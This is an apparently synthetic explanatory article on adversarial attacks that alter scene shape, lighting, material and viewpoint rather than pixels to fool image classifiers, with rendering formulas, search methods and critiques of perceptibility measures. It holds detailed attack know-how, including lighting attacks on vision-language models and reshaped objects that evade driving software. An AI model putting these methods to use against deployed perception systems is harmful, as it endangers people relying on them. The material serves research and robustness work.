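# Adversarial changes to shape, lighting, material and viewpoint instead of pixels

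## What does it mean to attack the scene instead of the pixels?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a neural network, a program that learned its task from examples, gives a wrong answer. In computer vision the input is an image, and most attacks change its pixels directly. A scene-parameter attack instead changes an object's shape, material or orientation, the lighting, or the camera's position. The attacker normally makes these changes in a computer model of the scene, then uses a graphics program to produce the image.

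Pixel attacks came first, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a classifier (a network that names what an image shows) got right, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network label x + r as l. They made AlexNet, a well-known classifier at the time, label pictures of quite different things "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, while adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller brought its accuracy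 to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the effect to the number of pixels. Suppose a network's score for a label were a weighted sum of the n numbers in the image, with weights of average size m. An attacker who can change each number by at most ε could raise the score by εmn by moving every number ε in the direction of its weight's sign. ε stays fixed as n grows with the image, and n is already about 150,000 for a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they are close enough that the same method works reliably on them, with the network's gradient (the direction in which its error grows fastest) in place of the weights. The argument depends on the attacker being able to change each pixel independently, which an attacker who changes scene parameters cannot do.

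A norm measures the size of a whole change as a single number, such as the largest change to any one pixel. The pixel norm-ball is the set of images within ε of the original under the chosen norm. An attacker may use any image in this set, even one that no camera could have taken. Researchers still state the problem this way. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, opens with a picture of a panda and a second picture that looks identical, is a tiny distance away and gets a different label.

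### A renderer in front of the network

A photograph begins with objects and light, and the pixels come last. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, wrote that order into the mathematics by putting a renderer in front of the network:

prediction = f(r(X))

X stands for the scene parameters, the numbers that describe the scene; r is the renderer, the program that turns them into an image; and f is the network. A pixel attacker adds any change η that fits inside the norm-ball to the rendered image, so the network receives r(X) + η. A scene-parameter attacker changes X by some ΔX and can change the image only through r, so the network receives r(X + ΔX).

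A renderer stores an object such as a mug as a mesh of flat triangles, called faces. The corners of the triangles are vertices, and each vertex has three coordinates. Each face also has a surface normal, an arrow of length one, perpendicular to the face, that records which way the surface points there. The vertices determine the normals, so pushing one vertex inwards tilts every face that shares it. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) reshapes objects by moving vertices. Zeng and colleagues instead treat the normals as an image, with two angles per pixel, and let the attack change each pixel's normal separately. This is convenient, but normals changed one by one need not fit together into any possible surface. An attack on normals is therefore weaker evidence about real objects than an attack on vertices.

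Two quantities describe the mug's material. Albedo is the fraction of light of each colour that a point on the surface reflects. White clay reflects most light of every colour, while a blue stripe reflects mostly blue. The texture is the pattern of albedo over the surface. The bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF) also accounts for direction, describing how much light the material reflects from each incoming direction to each outgoing one. Unglazed clay reflects light roughly equally in every direction. Glaze reflects a good part of the lamp's light at one angle, as a mirror would, so a highlight slides across a glazed mug when the onlooker moves.

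The lamp needs a position and a strength. Light from a whole room, with a window and pale walls, needs more numbers and is usually stored as an environment map, a panorama that records how much light arrives from each direction. Pose is the mug's rotation and position, which determine, for instance, whether the handle shows. Viewpoint is the camera's rotation and position. In one of Zeng and colleagues' set-ups, the attacker could change fourteen numbers: five for the light and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. A pixel attacker could change well over a hundred thousand numbers in the same network's input.

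### One lamp, many pixels

A matt surface shows most simply how these numbers become an image. Lambert's law, which the textbook chapter *Radiometry* explains, ties the light that a patch of surface receives to its tilt: the amount varies as the cosine of the angle that the normal makes with the direction of the lamp. A patch that faces the lamp squarely catches the full beam; on a tilted patch the same beam spreads over more area. A matt surface then scatters what it reflects evenly, so the viewing direction drops out of the result, as the University of Toronto lecture notes *Light and Reflectance Models* show. For a lamp of strength one that leaves

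brightness = albedo × cos θ

where θ is the angle between normal and light. Past 90 degrees the patch faces away and its brightness is zero.

If the mug has an albedo of 0.8, a face at 60 degrees to the lamp has a brightness of 0.40. Tilting that face three degrees further away lowers its brightness to about 0.36, a drop of about nine steps out of 255. The same tilt changes the brightness of a face pointed straight at the lamp by less than a third of a step. So a shallow dent can show clearly where the mug's surface curves away from the lamp and be invisible where it faces the lamp.

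Changes to the scene also differ in how many pixels they affect. Suppose the mug fills 20,000 pixels and 5,000 of its faces point towards the camera. Each face then covers about four pixels, and altering its normal changes only those four. Moving the lamp changes θ for every face it shines on, so the whole lit side changes at once. Some parts get brighter and others darker, by amounts that depend on the mug's shape and albedo, and the attacker can't brighten one pixel without affecting its neighbour. Zeng and colleagues found normals much easier to attack than light or material, and they attribute this to the difference in how many pixels each change affects.

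With several lamps, the brightnesses add up. Liu and colleagues sum over every direction from which light can arrive, and describe the surrounding light with spherical harmonics, smooth functions on the sphere that combine to form a lighting pattern as pure tones combine to form a sound. *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps*, by Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan, showed that nine coefficients per colour channel reproduce the distant light falling on a matt object with an average error of 1%. Liu and colleagues use 49 per channel.

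For speed, their renderer treats every material as matt and every light as far away, and it lets light travel only from source to surface to camera. The mug therefore casts no shadow on the table and receives no light reflected from it. An attack that works on these images may not work in a more realistic renderer, and it is even less certain to work on a real mug.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

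The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case. A scene-parameter attacker also needs a model of the scene. Even an attacker who knows every weight in f can do little without a mesh of the mug and a renderer whose images resemble what the real camera would record.

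Attacks also differ in the error they are meant to cause. In an example from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), an attack is targeted if it must make the network call a cat a dog, and untargeted if any answer other than "cat" will do.

The success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error, counting only inputs that the network first classified correctly. This rate depends on the choice of starting images. For one experiment, Zeng and colleagues took from each object class the five images that the network ResNet-34 classified correctly with the most confidence, then dropped those that AlexNet got wrong, leaving 233. Confident cases are presumably harder to overturn than average ones, so a rate measured on them can't be compared directly with a rate measured on borderline images.

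An attack transfers when it succeeds against something that the attacker did not use to compute it. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fairly large share of the examples they made for one network also fooled others, even those trained on different images. An altered object in a scene, such as a mug, may face not only a new network but also a new renderer, a real camera, or a viewpoint that the attacker never tried. Liu and colleagues tested unseen networks and unseen viewpoints separately.

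### Why leave pixel space?

Zeng et al. and Liu et al. both objected that independent pixel changes rarely correspond to anything that can happen in front of a camera. Zeng et al. point out that such changes can be interpreted physically as a change of albedo at every point. On the mug, that would mean painting thousands of specks, each a slightly different shade from the next and each lined up with one pixel of one camera. Turning the mug or moving the lamp is very unlikely to produce such a pattern.

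Zeng and colleagues also tested this experimentally by searching for normals, light and material that would reproduce the images from finished pixel attacks. The search barely reduced the distance between the rendered and attacked images. For AlexNet, the wrong label survived in only 8 cases, and the true label nearly always came back. This doesn't prove that no such scene exists, and they acknowledge that their rendering model was imperfect. Still, the shading rule makes the result unsurprising. Even normals, which act almost pixel by pixel, scale red, green and blue together under a white light, whereas a pixel attack changes the three separately.

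Liu and colleagues also argue that defending a network against pixel noise protects it from unrealistic images and may help little against changes that occur in the real world. They object to the size limit on pixel attacks too. Pixel changes have to stay tiny because large ones look like static, but a change in lighting can alter every pixel drastically and still leave an ordinary picture. In their examples, where the largest change to a pixel reaches about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel attack ruins the image, while the relit and reshaped objects still look like objects. The evidence for this is a set of sample pictures that readers judge by eye, though the contrast is obvious.

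Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". They prefer to call an input adversarial if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, however far it is from an original. Many scene-parameter attacks are plainly visible, so they count as adversarial only under this wider definition.

Attackers had already made physical attacks without changing shape or light, by printing altered pictures and, in a case that NIST describes, sticking black and white stickers on road signs. Liu and colleagues regard such attacks as variants of the pixel norm-ball, because each point of the texture still changes independently. That seems fair mathematically, but it is less convincing as a description of what people can do, because a change with a clear physical meaning can still be hard to make. A sticker takes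 an afternoon, whereas a mug with thousands of slightly displaced vertices requires precise manufacture, and Zeng and colleagues suggest using a finely controlled robot for some of their own small movements.

Most work still alters texture. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 28 works on attacks that use differentiable renderers, which also calculate how each pixel changes with each scene parameter. It counted 15 that alter texture, 7 geometry, 5 pose, 2 illumination and 1 the camera. More recently, *Tex3D* (2026) repaints objects without changing their geometry to disrupt models that steer robots from camera images and written instructions. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) uses light to attack models that take in both images and text.

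The importance of scene-parameter attacks depends partly on how effective they are when the attacker can change only vertices, lights, materials, objects and cameras. It also depends on whether such changes would ever occur in front of a real camera, by design or by accident.

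## How does an attacker compute which way to move a vertex or a light?

A mesh of the mug with 10,000 vertices has 30,000 coordinates, and the attacker has to decide whether to raise or lower each one. With white-box access and a differentiable renderer, a single calculation gives all 30,000 directions. It uses the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies rates of change along a sequence. If moving a vertex by a millimetre tilts a face by ten degrees, and each degree darkens a pixel by two levels, then the millimetre darkens the pixel by twenty levels. Liu and colleagues extend the sequence from the pixel to the network's output, and do the same for lights.

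### From the network's answer to the pixels

The calculation starts at the far end, with a cost: a single number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. Liu and colleagues use

C = −CrossEntropy(f(I), L_d) + CrossEntropy(f(I), L_i)

Here I is the image and f(I) is the network's output, a probability for every label. L_d is the label whose probability the attacker wants to decrease, normally the correct one, and L_i is the label to increase. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives a label, so the cost is log p(L_d) − log p(L_i). If the network gives "mug" a probability of 0.90 and "bucket" 0.01, the cost is about 4.5. If the attack shifts these to 0.20 and 0.60, the cost drops to about −1.1. A negative cost means that "bucket" has a higher probability than "mug". For an untargeted attack, the attacker leaves out the second term.

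The attacker next needs ∂C/∂I, the rate at which the cost changes with each number in the image. The attacker computes this gradient with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output one layer at a time. Engineers use the same method to adjust a network's weights during training, but here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the image. A pixel attacker can stop at this point, but a scene-parameter attacker still has to find a change of light or shape that moves the pixels in roughly the right directions.

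### From the pixels to the lights

For lighting numbers U, one more factor completes the chain:

∂C/∂U = ∂C/∂I × ∂I/∂U

The simplest case is a single lamp of adjustable strength. A matt patch has a brightness of strength × albedo × cos θ, so each extra unit of strength adds albedo × cos θ to its pixel. Take two pixels for which this product is 0.7 and 0.6. Suppose that brightening the first lowers the attacker's loss by 2 per unit, while brightening the second raises it by 2. A stronger lamp then changes the loss by −1.4 + 1.2 = −0.2 per unit. The attacker should therefore turn the lamp up, but the loss falls only slightly because the two effects nearly cancel. An attacker who could edit pixels directly would brighten the first and darken the second, so that both changes lowered the loss.

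Light from a whole room works the same way with more numbers. In Liu and colleagues' renderer, a face with normal n has

brightness = albedo × Σ A_l U_lm Y_lm(n)

Y_lm(n) is the value of one spherical harmonic in the direction of the normal, and U_lm is the amount of that harmonic in the light. The index l runs from 0 to 6, with higher values for finer patterns, and m distinguishes patterns of equal fineness. A_l is how strongly a matt surface responds to patterns of fineness l. The brightness is a weighted sum of the U_lm, so its derivative with respect to each U_lm is albedo × A_l × Y_lm(n), whatever the current lighting. The attacker multiplies this derivative by the pixel gradient and sums over all the pixels, which gives 49 numbers for each colour channel, or 147 in all.

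Most of those numbers have little or no effect on the image, because a matt surface collects light from half of all directions at once, which blurs away fine patterns in the lighting. Liu and colleagues' formula gives weights A_l of π, 2π/3 and π/4 for the three coarsest levels, then 0, −π/24, 0 and π/64 for the finer ones. So 18 of the 49 coefficients have no effect, another 22 have a slight one, and the remaining nine give the attacker nearly all of their control. Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan found that these same nine are sufficient to light a matt object.

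The attacker then takes a small step against the gradient:

U ← U − γ ∂C/∂U

where γ sets the step's size. The network's response is not a straight line, so the attacker renders the new image, computes a new gradient and steps again. Liu and colleagues usually needed fewer than ten steps, which took a few seconds. Zeng and colleagues, with their differentiable renderer, kept only the sign of each derivative, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with pixels. Nothing in the cost keeps the light reasonable. In one experiment Liu and colleagues stopped the search after 30 steps, partly so that it would not simply turn the lights off.

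The chain is easy to extend. To fool the network from several cameras at once, Liu and colleagues add up the gradients from all the views before each step. To restrict the attack to daylight, they add a link that computes the harmonic coefficients from a model of the sky with three parameters (two angles for the sun and one for haze). They still found skies that caused errors, but this was harder with only three parameters to vary.

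### From the pixels to the vertices

In this renderer a vertex affects the image through the normals of the faces around it, so the chain has three factors:

∂C/∂V = ∂C/∂I × ∂I/∂N × ∂N/∂V

V stands for the vertex positions and N for the normals. Under one lamp, brightness is albedo × (n · s), where s is an arrow of length one pointing at the lamp and n · s equals cos θ. The middle factor is the derivative of brightness with respect to n, which is albedo × s, so a face brightens when its normal leans towards the lamp. Under harmonic lighting, the attacker differentiates each Y_lm(n) instead.

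The last factor is pure geometry. Take one corner v of a triangular face, and let h be the height vector, the shortest arrow from the opposite edge to that corner. Then

∂n/∂v = −h nᵀ / ‖h‖²

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, the triangle's height. The term nᵀ picks out the part of the corner's movement that runs along the normal. Sliding the corner about within the plane of the triangle therefore changes nothing, since the face still points the same way. The h in front gives the direction in which the normal leans, and dividing by ‖h‖² leaves a rate of 1/‖h‖. Moving the corner a small distance d along the normal tilts the face by d/‖h‖ radians.

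Liu and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but it needs one if h runs from the edge to the corner, as they define it, because the normal leans away from a corner when that corner rises. The size of the tilt is not in doubt, since Tamstorf and Grinspun's cloth-simulation paper, *Discrete bending forces and their Jacobians*, gives the same rate of one over the height for the angle between two neighbouring faces.

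A vertex is the smallest thing the attacker can move, but it typically belongs to about six faces, so the attacker adds up the effects on all of them. Pushing the vertex outwards raises a tiny pyramid. The faces on the lamp's side turn towards the lamp and brighten, while those on the far side turn away and darken.

### The same movement on a large and a small triangle

Liu and colleagues scale their objects to run from −1 to 1, and in one experiment they let each vertex move at most 0.002 along each axis. That limit is a thousandth of the object's width, or 0.1 millimetres on a mug ten centimetres across.

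Suppose a vertex moves by 0.002 along the normal of a triangle whose height is 0.1. The face tilts by 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. If the face is perfectly white (an albedo of 1) and tilts straight towards a lamp of strength 1 that starts at 45 degrees to its normal, its brightness rises from 0.707 to 0.721. Few people would notice this change, which is about 4 levels out of 255.

If the triangle's height is only 0.01, a tenth of the earlier height, the same 0.002 movement of the vertex tilts the face by about 11 degrees. Tilting toward the lamp raises the face's brightness to 0.832, a change of about 32 levels, while tilting away darkens it by about 39 levels.

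This is a good reason to subdivide the mesh before attacking it. Liu and colleagues subdivide their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices, which they say gives the attack more numbers to adjust. The same vertex movement also changes the brightness of a smaller triangle more. On a sphere of radius 1, a mesh of 10,000 vertices has triangles about 0.033 high, so a movement of 0.002 changes the brightness of a white face at 45 degrees by about 11 levels. Smaller faces also cover fewer pixels each, which brings the attacker a little closer to the fine control of a pixel attacker.

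A subdivided mesh takes more computation. In Liu and colleagues' tests, OpenDR, an earlier differentiable renderer that derives its gradients automatically, ran out of memory with more than 3,500 variables. Their renderer uses derivatives worked out by hand and handled more than 100,000, enough for the 30,000 coordinates of such a mesh.

### What the renderer leaves out

These formulas are short because the renderer simplifies the physics, and each simplification takes some possible attacks off the table.

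With only matt materials, the attacker can't place a glint where it would confuse the network. Because all light comes from far away, two faces with the same normal and albedo have the same brightness wherever they are on the object. That excludes a bedside lamp close to one side of the mug, a torch pointed at the handle, and a projector. Without shadows or light reflected between surfaces, a dent can't shade itself and a red tablecloth can't tint the clay.

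The renderer also gives each face a single albedo, so a pattern can't vary within a face, and the derivative leaves out any stretching of the pattern when vertices move. This probably matters little on a finely divided mesh.

The treatment of visibility is a more serious limitation. When Liu and colleagues differentiate the image, they assume that every pixel goes on showing the same face, which fails at the object's outline. If the mug's edge moves across a pixel, that pixel jumps from white clay to brown table, but the computed derivative omits the change. The same happens when the handle starts to cover part of the body. The new image after each step shows the new outline, but the derivative can't guide the search towards a useful change in the silhouette. The approximation is sensible for movements of 0.002 but poor for large ones. Liu, Tao and Jacobson (2018), who describe a related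 method for editing surfaces in *Paparazzi*, say that predicting changes in visibility would help to create large deformations.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) argue in *Strike (with) a Pose* that because Liu and colleagues keep the movements too small to change what is visible, the result is effectively similar to altering the texture. That is fair for a single image, because a face that has tilted away from the lamp looks just like a face with darker paint. But if the lamp moves to the other side of the mug, the dark tilted faces become bright, while dark paint stays dark.

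### Searching without gradients

Turning an object or moving it changes what is visible all the time, so a derivative that ignores visibility is of little use. Many good renderers also provide no derivatives at all. Zeng and colleagues wanted the more realistic images of Blender, a free 3D graphics program, and so had to measure the slope by experiment. For one scene parameter x and a small distance δ,

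∂C/∂x ≈ [C(x + δ) − C(x − δ)] / 2δ

In the method of finite differences, the attacker increases the parameter slightly, renders the image and reads the network's output, then does the same after decreasing the parameter slightly. This method needs only the network's probabilities, so it also works as a black-box attack.

A complete gradient takes two images per parameter, so Zeng and colleagues' fourteen parameters take 28 images, and the mug's 30,000 vertex coordinates would take 60,000. To save time, Zeng and colleagues can update a random subset of the parameters at each step, a procedure called zeroth-order coordinate descent ("zeroth-order" because it uses only values of the objective, not its derivatives). They nudged each parameter by 0.0001 and used Adam, a common training algorithm that adapts the step for each parameter to its recent slopes. They allowed up to 500 steps against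 AlexNet and 200 against ResNet-34.

An attacker can also try values at random when there are only a few parameters. Alcorn and colleagues did this for pose, which takes six numbers, three for rotation and three for position. They had found that an object's distance from the camera strongly affects the network's output, so their search tried ten random poses at each of 30 distances, picked the two most promising distances and drew new poses from the range between them. Random search doesn't follow slopes, so it can't get stuck at a point where every small change makes the attack weaker. Alcorn and colleagues found that the loss had many such points as an object turned.

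They compared three searches on targeted attacks against Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google. The objects were 30 detailed models, mostly of vehicles and street furniture. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often in earlier random poses, so they already knew that some pose could produce each one. They ran 50 trials for every pair of object and target. Each trial ran for 100 steps, starting from a pose found in the sweep over distances.

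| Search | Median share of trials that reached the target label | Median probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradients from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Alcorn and colleagues warn that the last row is not directly comparable with the other two. It comes from a different renderer, which smooths the jump in a pixel's colour when an edge crosses it so that a usable derivative exists. They had to match its lighting to the other renderer's by eye and subdivide the objects by hand, and small differences in the images remained. They still believe that the renderer's gradients were worse. In preliminary trials that used the differentiable renderer for both methods, finite differences again did better, though they don't publish those figures. They also tried to improve the gradients by building each pose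 from 50 successive rotations, which helped, so they kept it for the comparison. Viewing the object from six cameras made the results worse, and the success rate for a model of a bald eagle fell from 44% to 23%.

The first two rows also differ in how many images each method used. Alcorn and colleagues gave each method the same number of steps, but finite differences took more images per step than random search. They replaced each angle with its cosine and sine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree count as neighbours, and this turned six parameters into nine. Finite differences then need 18 images per step, or 1,800 in a trial, while a random search that draws one new pose per step, as they describe it, needs 100. With an equal number of images, random search might have closed much of the gap. The hit rate differed by 14 points even though the network, objects and targets were the same in both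 rows, so a success rate depends on the search as well as the network. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no damaging pose exists.

Evolutionary search falls between following a slope and guessing at random. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used it in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* to find small changes of camera or light that make a network fail. They described the camera with ten numbers and each light with eleven. The search starts from settings at which the network is right and scatters a group of random variations around them. It renders each variation and stops if the network gets any of them wrong. Otherwise it ranks them by the probability the network assigns to the correct class, moves the centre of the scatter towards those with the lowest, and stretches the scatter in the directions that lowered it. If moving the camera left while tilting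 it up lowers the probability most, the next group spreads out along that combination. Madan and colleagues allowed 15 rounds.

Their renderer was differentiable, so they could have followed its gradients, but they report that gradient descent struggled in their scenes and attribute this to the small number of parameters. That explanation fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny changes add up. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes well, but with only ten parameters, each may have to change so much that the gradient at the starting point no longer predicts the effect well.

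Madan and colleagues used evolutionary search successfully on as few as three parameters, but the method doesn't scale to a mesh. It stores a table of how every parameter should vary with every other, which for the mug's 30,000 coordinates would have 900 million entries.

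## How small is a change of shape or light?

A pixel attacker changes only pixel values, so a single number can describe the size of the change. A scene-parameter attacker may move vertices by fractions of a millimetre, turn the mug a few degrees and brighten the lamp, and there is no natural way to convert between millimetres, degrees and lamp strength. Researchers therefore measure the change in either the resulting image or the scene parameters. The same change can be very small by one measure and large by the other.

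### Measuring the image

Zeng and colleagues define the perceptibility of a change as

p = √( (1/N) Σ ‖Δy‖² )

where N is the number of pixels and ‖Δy‖² adds up the squared changes in one pixel's red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing all three colours of every pixel by one step out of 255 gives a p of about 0.0068. Their pixel attacks on AlexNet averaged 0.0057, which is less than that. Attacks through the lighting averaged 0.0258, equivalent to nearly four steps everywhere, and attacks on ResNet-34 through the material averaged 0.0552, or about eight steps.

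They measured changes in the image so that every attack could be judged on the same scale. The scene parameters have different units and ranges, with no obvious common threshold. With their differentiable renderer, they also clipped any pixel that changed by more than 18 steps. A clipped image no longer matches its scene exactly, but clipping was rare. Attacks on normals against ResNet-34 averaged 6.3 clipped pixels out of about 200,000. With Blender, they set no limit and instead added the squared image change to the attacker's loss, so that the search would balance success against visibility.

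Continuity guarantees that a small enough change in the scene makes only a small change in the image. Zeng and colleagues also argue that it guarantees the converse, but an attacker can spin a plain white cup without a handle through any angle without changing a pixel. Likewise, the 18 lighting coefficients that have no effect in Liu and colleagues' renderer could change by any amount while p stayed at zero.

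Because p is an average, it also doesn't show where the change is. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, blackening a white patch of ten by ten pixels on a mug gives a p of about 0.077. Dimming the whole picture by 11 steps gives nearly the same value. Anyone would notice the black square, but few people would notice the dimming unless they had the original beside it. If the photographer doubles the picture's width and height by including more blank wall, p halves, although the mug and the change to it are the same.

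The measure works worst for changes of pose. Suppose the mug makes a half-turn, so that its handle moves from right to left. About 2,000 pixels change from clay to table and another 2,000 from table to clay. If each changes by 0.5 in every colour, p is about 0.24, more than 40 times the average for the pixel attacks on AlexNet, even though everyone still sees a mug.

Researchers hope to get closer to human judgement with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). This distance passes both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses, called features, instead of the pixels. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, write it as

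LPIPS(X, X′) = Σ ‖f_l(X) − f_l(X′)‖²

where f_l(X) stands for the features of image X at layer l, and the sum runs over the layers. The standard version also weights the features to fit people's judgements of which images look alike. They relight photographs to mislead vision-language models, and they add LPIPS to the attacker's cost to keep the search away from overexposed and underexposed pictures.

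A low LPIPS value can be misleading if the object is small in the picture. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) reshaped traffic cones, benches and toy cars so that driving software would overlook them. They report an average LPIPS of 0.10, which they liken to the values for image-restoration methods whose results people generally can't tell from real pictures. But they computed it on the whole view of the road, with the object seven metres ahead, so the two pictures were mostly identical. When they cut the permitted movement of the cone's vertices from 2 centimetres to 0.5, LPIPS fell only from 0.06 to 0.05.

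### Measuring the scene parameters

The alternative is to limit the scene parameters themselves. Liu and colleagues call the resulting set of permitted scenes a parametric norm-ball. In one experiment they used

max |ΔU| ≤ 0.1 and max |ΔV| ≤ 0.002

so no lighting coefficient could change by more than 0.1, and no vertex could move more than 0.002 along any axis.

A limit on how far vertices can move needs a unit. The same displacement is a number 100 times larger in centimetres than in metres. Scaling every object to the same range, such as −1 to 1, removes this problem, but the real distance allowed then grows with the object's size. A limit of 0.002 lets the vertices of a four-metre car move 40 times as far as those of a ten-centimetre mug. Cao and colleagues set their limit in real lengths, allowing 2 centimetres per axis on a cone one metre high.

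An attack tends to make the largest change its limit allows. In Cao and colleagues' attack on the cone, each vertex moved an average of 5.92 centimetres out of a possible 6, summed over the three axes. Nearly every vertex was therefore at or close to the limit on all three axes, about 3.4 centimetres from where it started.

A limit on how far each vertex can move also doesn't restrict how vertices move relative to each other. If every vertex moves 2 centimetres to the left, the whole cone shifts, but if neighbouring vertices move in opposite directions, the surface crumples. Cao and colleagues found that without further constraint, 89% of the faces on their attacked cones cut through other faces. Even when the surface stays intact, the same displacement can affect its shading very differently, because it tilts a small triangle much more than a large one.

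The limit on lighting has a similar problem, because equal changes to the coefficients can have very unequal effects. In Liu and colleagues' formula, raising the coefficient for uniform light by 0.1 brightens a white surface by about 23 steps out of 255. The same increase for one of the finest patterns changes the surface's brightness by at most slightly more than one step. The limit is also the same whatever the starting light, although an increase that is barely visible in sunshine may greatly change how a dim room looks.

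To stop surfaces from crumpling, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, penalise differences between neighbours. If Δv_i is the displacement of vertex i, and the inner sum runs over the vertices q that share an edge with it, their Laplacian loss is

L = Σ_i Σ_q ‖Δv_i − Δv_q‖²

They multiply it by a weight and add it to the attacker's loss. Cao and colleagues adopted the same term, mainly to make their objects easier to print. The term cut the share of intersecting faces from 89% to 14% and the average curvature from 1.68 to 0.69. An ordinary cone has an average curvature of 0.72.

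This loss measures roughness and can poorly reflect how far anything has moved. If the whole mug moves by a metre, every vertex has the same displacement, so all the differences and the loss are zero. Rotating the mug half a turn raises the loss, even though the mug keeps its shape, because vertices on different parts of it move in different directions.

The number of vertices can also affect the loss. Suppose an attacker divides every triangle into four and gives each vertex its own random displacement, of the same size as before. The mesh then has about four times as many vertices, and the loss is about four times as large. For a smooth bulge the loss hardly changes, because there are four times as many pairs of neighbours but each difference is half as big, so its square is a quarter as big. Dividing the loss by the number of vertices would keep it about the same for the random displacements,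 but would reduce it to about a quarter for the bulge.

This makes published values hard to interpret. For attacks on Inception-v3, Xiao and colleagues report an average loss of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, in a column headed "Avg. Distance", on objects scaled to run from −1 to 1. On a mug with 10,000 vertices, each with six neighbours, the displacements of neighbouring vertices would typically differ by about 0.002 millimetres if the figure is a sum, as the formula implies, or by about 0.2 millimetres if it is an average per vertex.

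Another option is the Chamfer distance, which Hull and colleagues list among the terms that keep attacked shapes realistic. It treats the original and the altered surface as two clouds of points, P and Q. A common form is

Chamfer(P, Q) = mean over P of min ‖p − q‖² + mean over Q of min ‖q − p‖²

The Chamfer distance is calculated by finding, for each point in one cloud, the nearest point in the other and squaring the distance between them. Unlike the Laplacian loss, it rises steeply when the mug moves by a metre, to about 1.8 square metres. It stays close to zero when a cup without a handle spins, which seems right, since the shape hasn't changed. But it barely increases when the surface has a single sharp defect, even one that a person would see or feel at once. On a mug with 10,000 points, pulling one point out into a spike a centimetre long adds about half as much as inflating the entire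 mug by a tenth of a millimetre.

### Asking people

None of these numbers directly measures what a person would notice, so some researchers have run human studies. Xiao and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them images of altered objects that had fooled a classifier. Each image appeared for 2 seconds, and the participant then had unlimited time to choose between the true label and the wrong label the attack had aimed for. Five people judged each image. The 49 participants made 3,820 judgments in total, and 99.29% were correct.

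That is strong evidence that people still recognised the objects, but not that they noticed nothing odd, because nobody asked them whether they did. Someone who has to choose between "aeroplane" and "bicycle" will pick "aeroplane" even if the wings are visibly dented. The researchers describe the study as a way to quantify realism and conclude that the changes are negligible to human perception, which goes beyond what they tested. There is also a small discrepancy in the design, since the stated limit of 50 trials per person would have allowed 49 people to produce at most 2,450 judgments.

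Cao and colleagues came closer to testing whether an adversarial object looks suspicious. They recruited 105 people with driving experience and showed them four red traffic cones: a normal one, the adversarial one and two ordinary cones with broken shapes. Each cone was placed in two real road scenes, once near and once far away. Participants judged whether each object was a valid traffic cone and which one had the most anomalous shape, with "no anomaly" as an option.

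About 60% of participants accepted the adversarial cone as valid, roughly the same share as for the normal cone and more than for the broken ones. They also picked the adversarial cone as the most anomalous less often than any other. Including normal and broken cones makes the study much more informative than one that uses only altered objects. However, about 40% of participants rejected even the normal cone, which Cao and colleagues attribute to imperfect colour and shading in the rendered images. If the rendering made every cone look slightly wrong, it could easily have hidden a dent. In the second question, participants may also have picked the broken cones over one with a milder deformation.

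*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes a study in which people rate images with altered lighting, meant to disrupt face-swapping programs. After practising on two clean images and two with obvious noise, participants see each test image for 2 seconds and have 10 seconds to score its artefacts from 1 to 5. The scores measure visible flaws but not whether participants notice a change in lighting, since someone could find a face oddly lit and still see no artefact.

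### Scoring naturalness without an original

LPIPS needs the original image for comparison. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also relights photographs to fool vision-language models, but scores the results with NIQE, which needs only the altered image. NIQE compares the statistics of small patches, such as their local contrast, with those of a collection of good photographs. A lower score means a more natural image.

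The naturalness scores are erratic. In tests on captions for photographs from MSCOCO, a standard image collection, the relit images aimed at a model called BLIP2 scored 8.35, which counts as more natural than the 9.52 of the untouched photographs. For the related model BLIP, relighting made the score much worse, raising it from 5.79 to 9.78. The scores of the untouched photographs also differ greatly between the two models, perhaps because the researchers prepared the images at different sizes. Such a score may detect noise and blur, but it can't show whether the light is plausible, because even a green glow from under a dinner table could have ordinary patch statistics.

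Yang and colleagues' formal definition is stricter, requiring the human visual system to respond to the altered image as it does to the original. Nobody can compute that, so their attack instead rewards similarity between the two images as encoded by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Like LPIPS, this uses a neural network in place of human judgment.

### Does the change have to be invisible?

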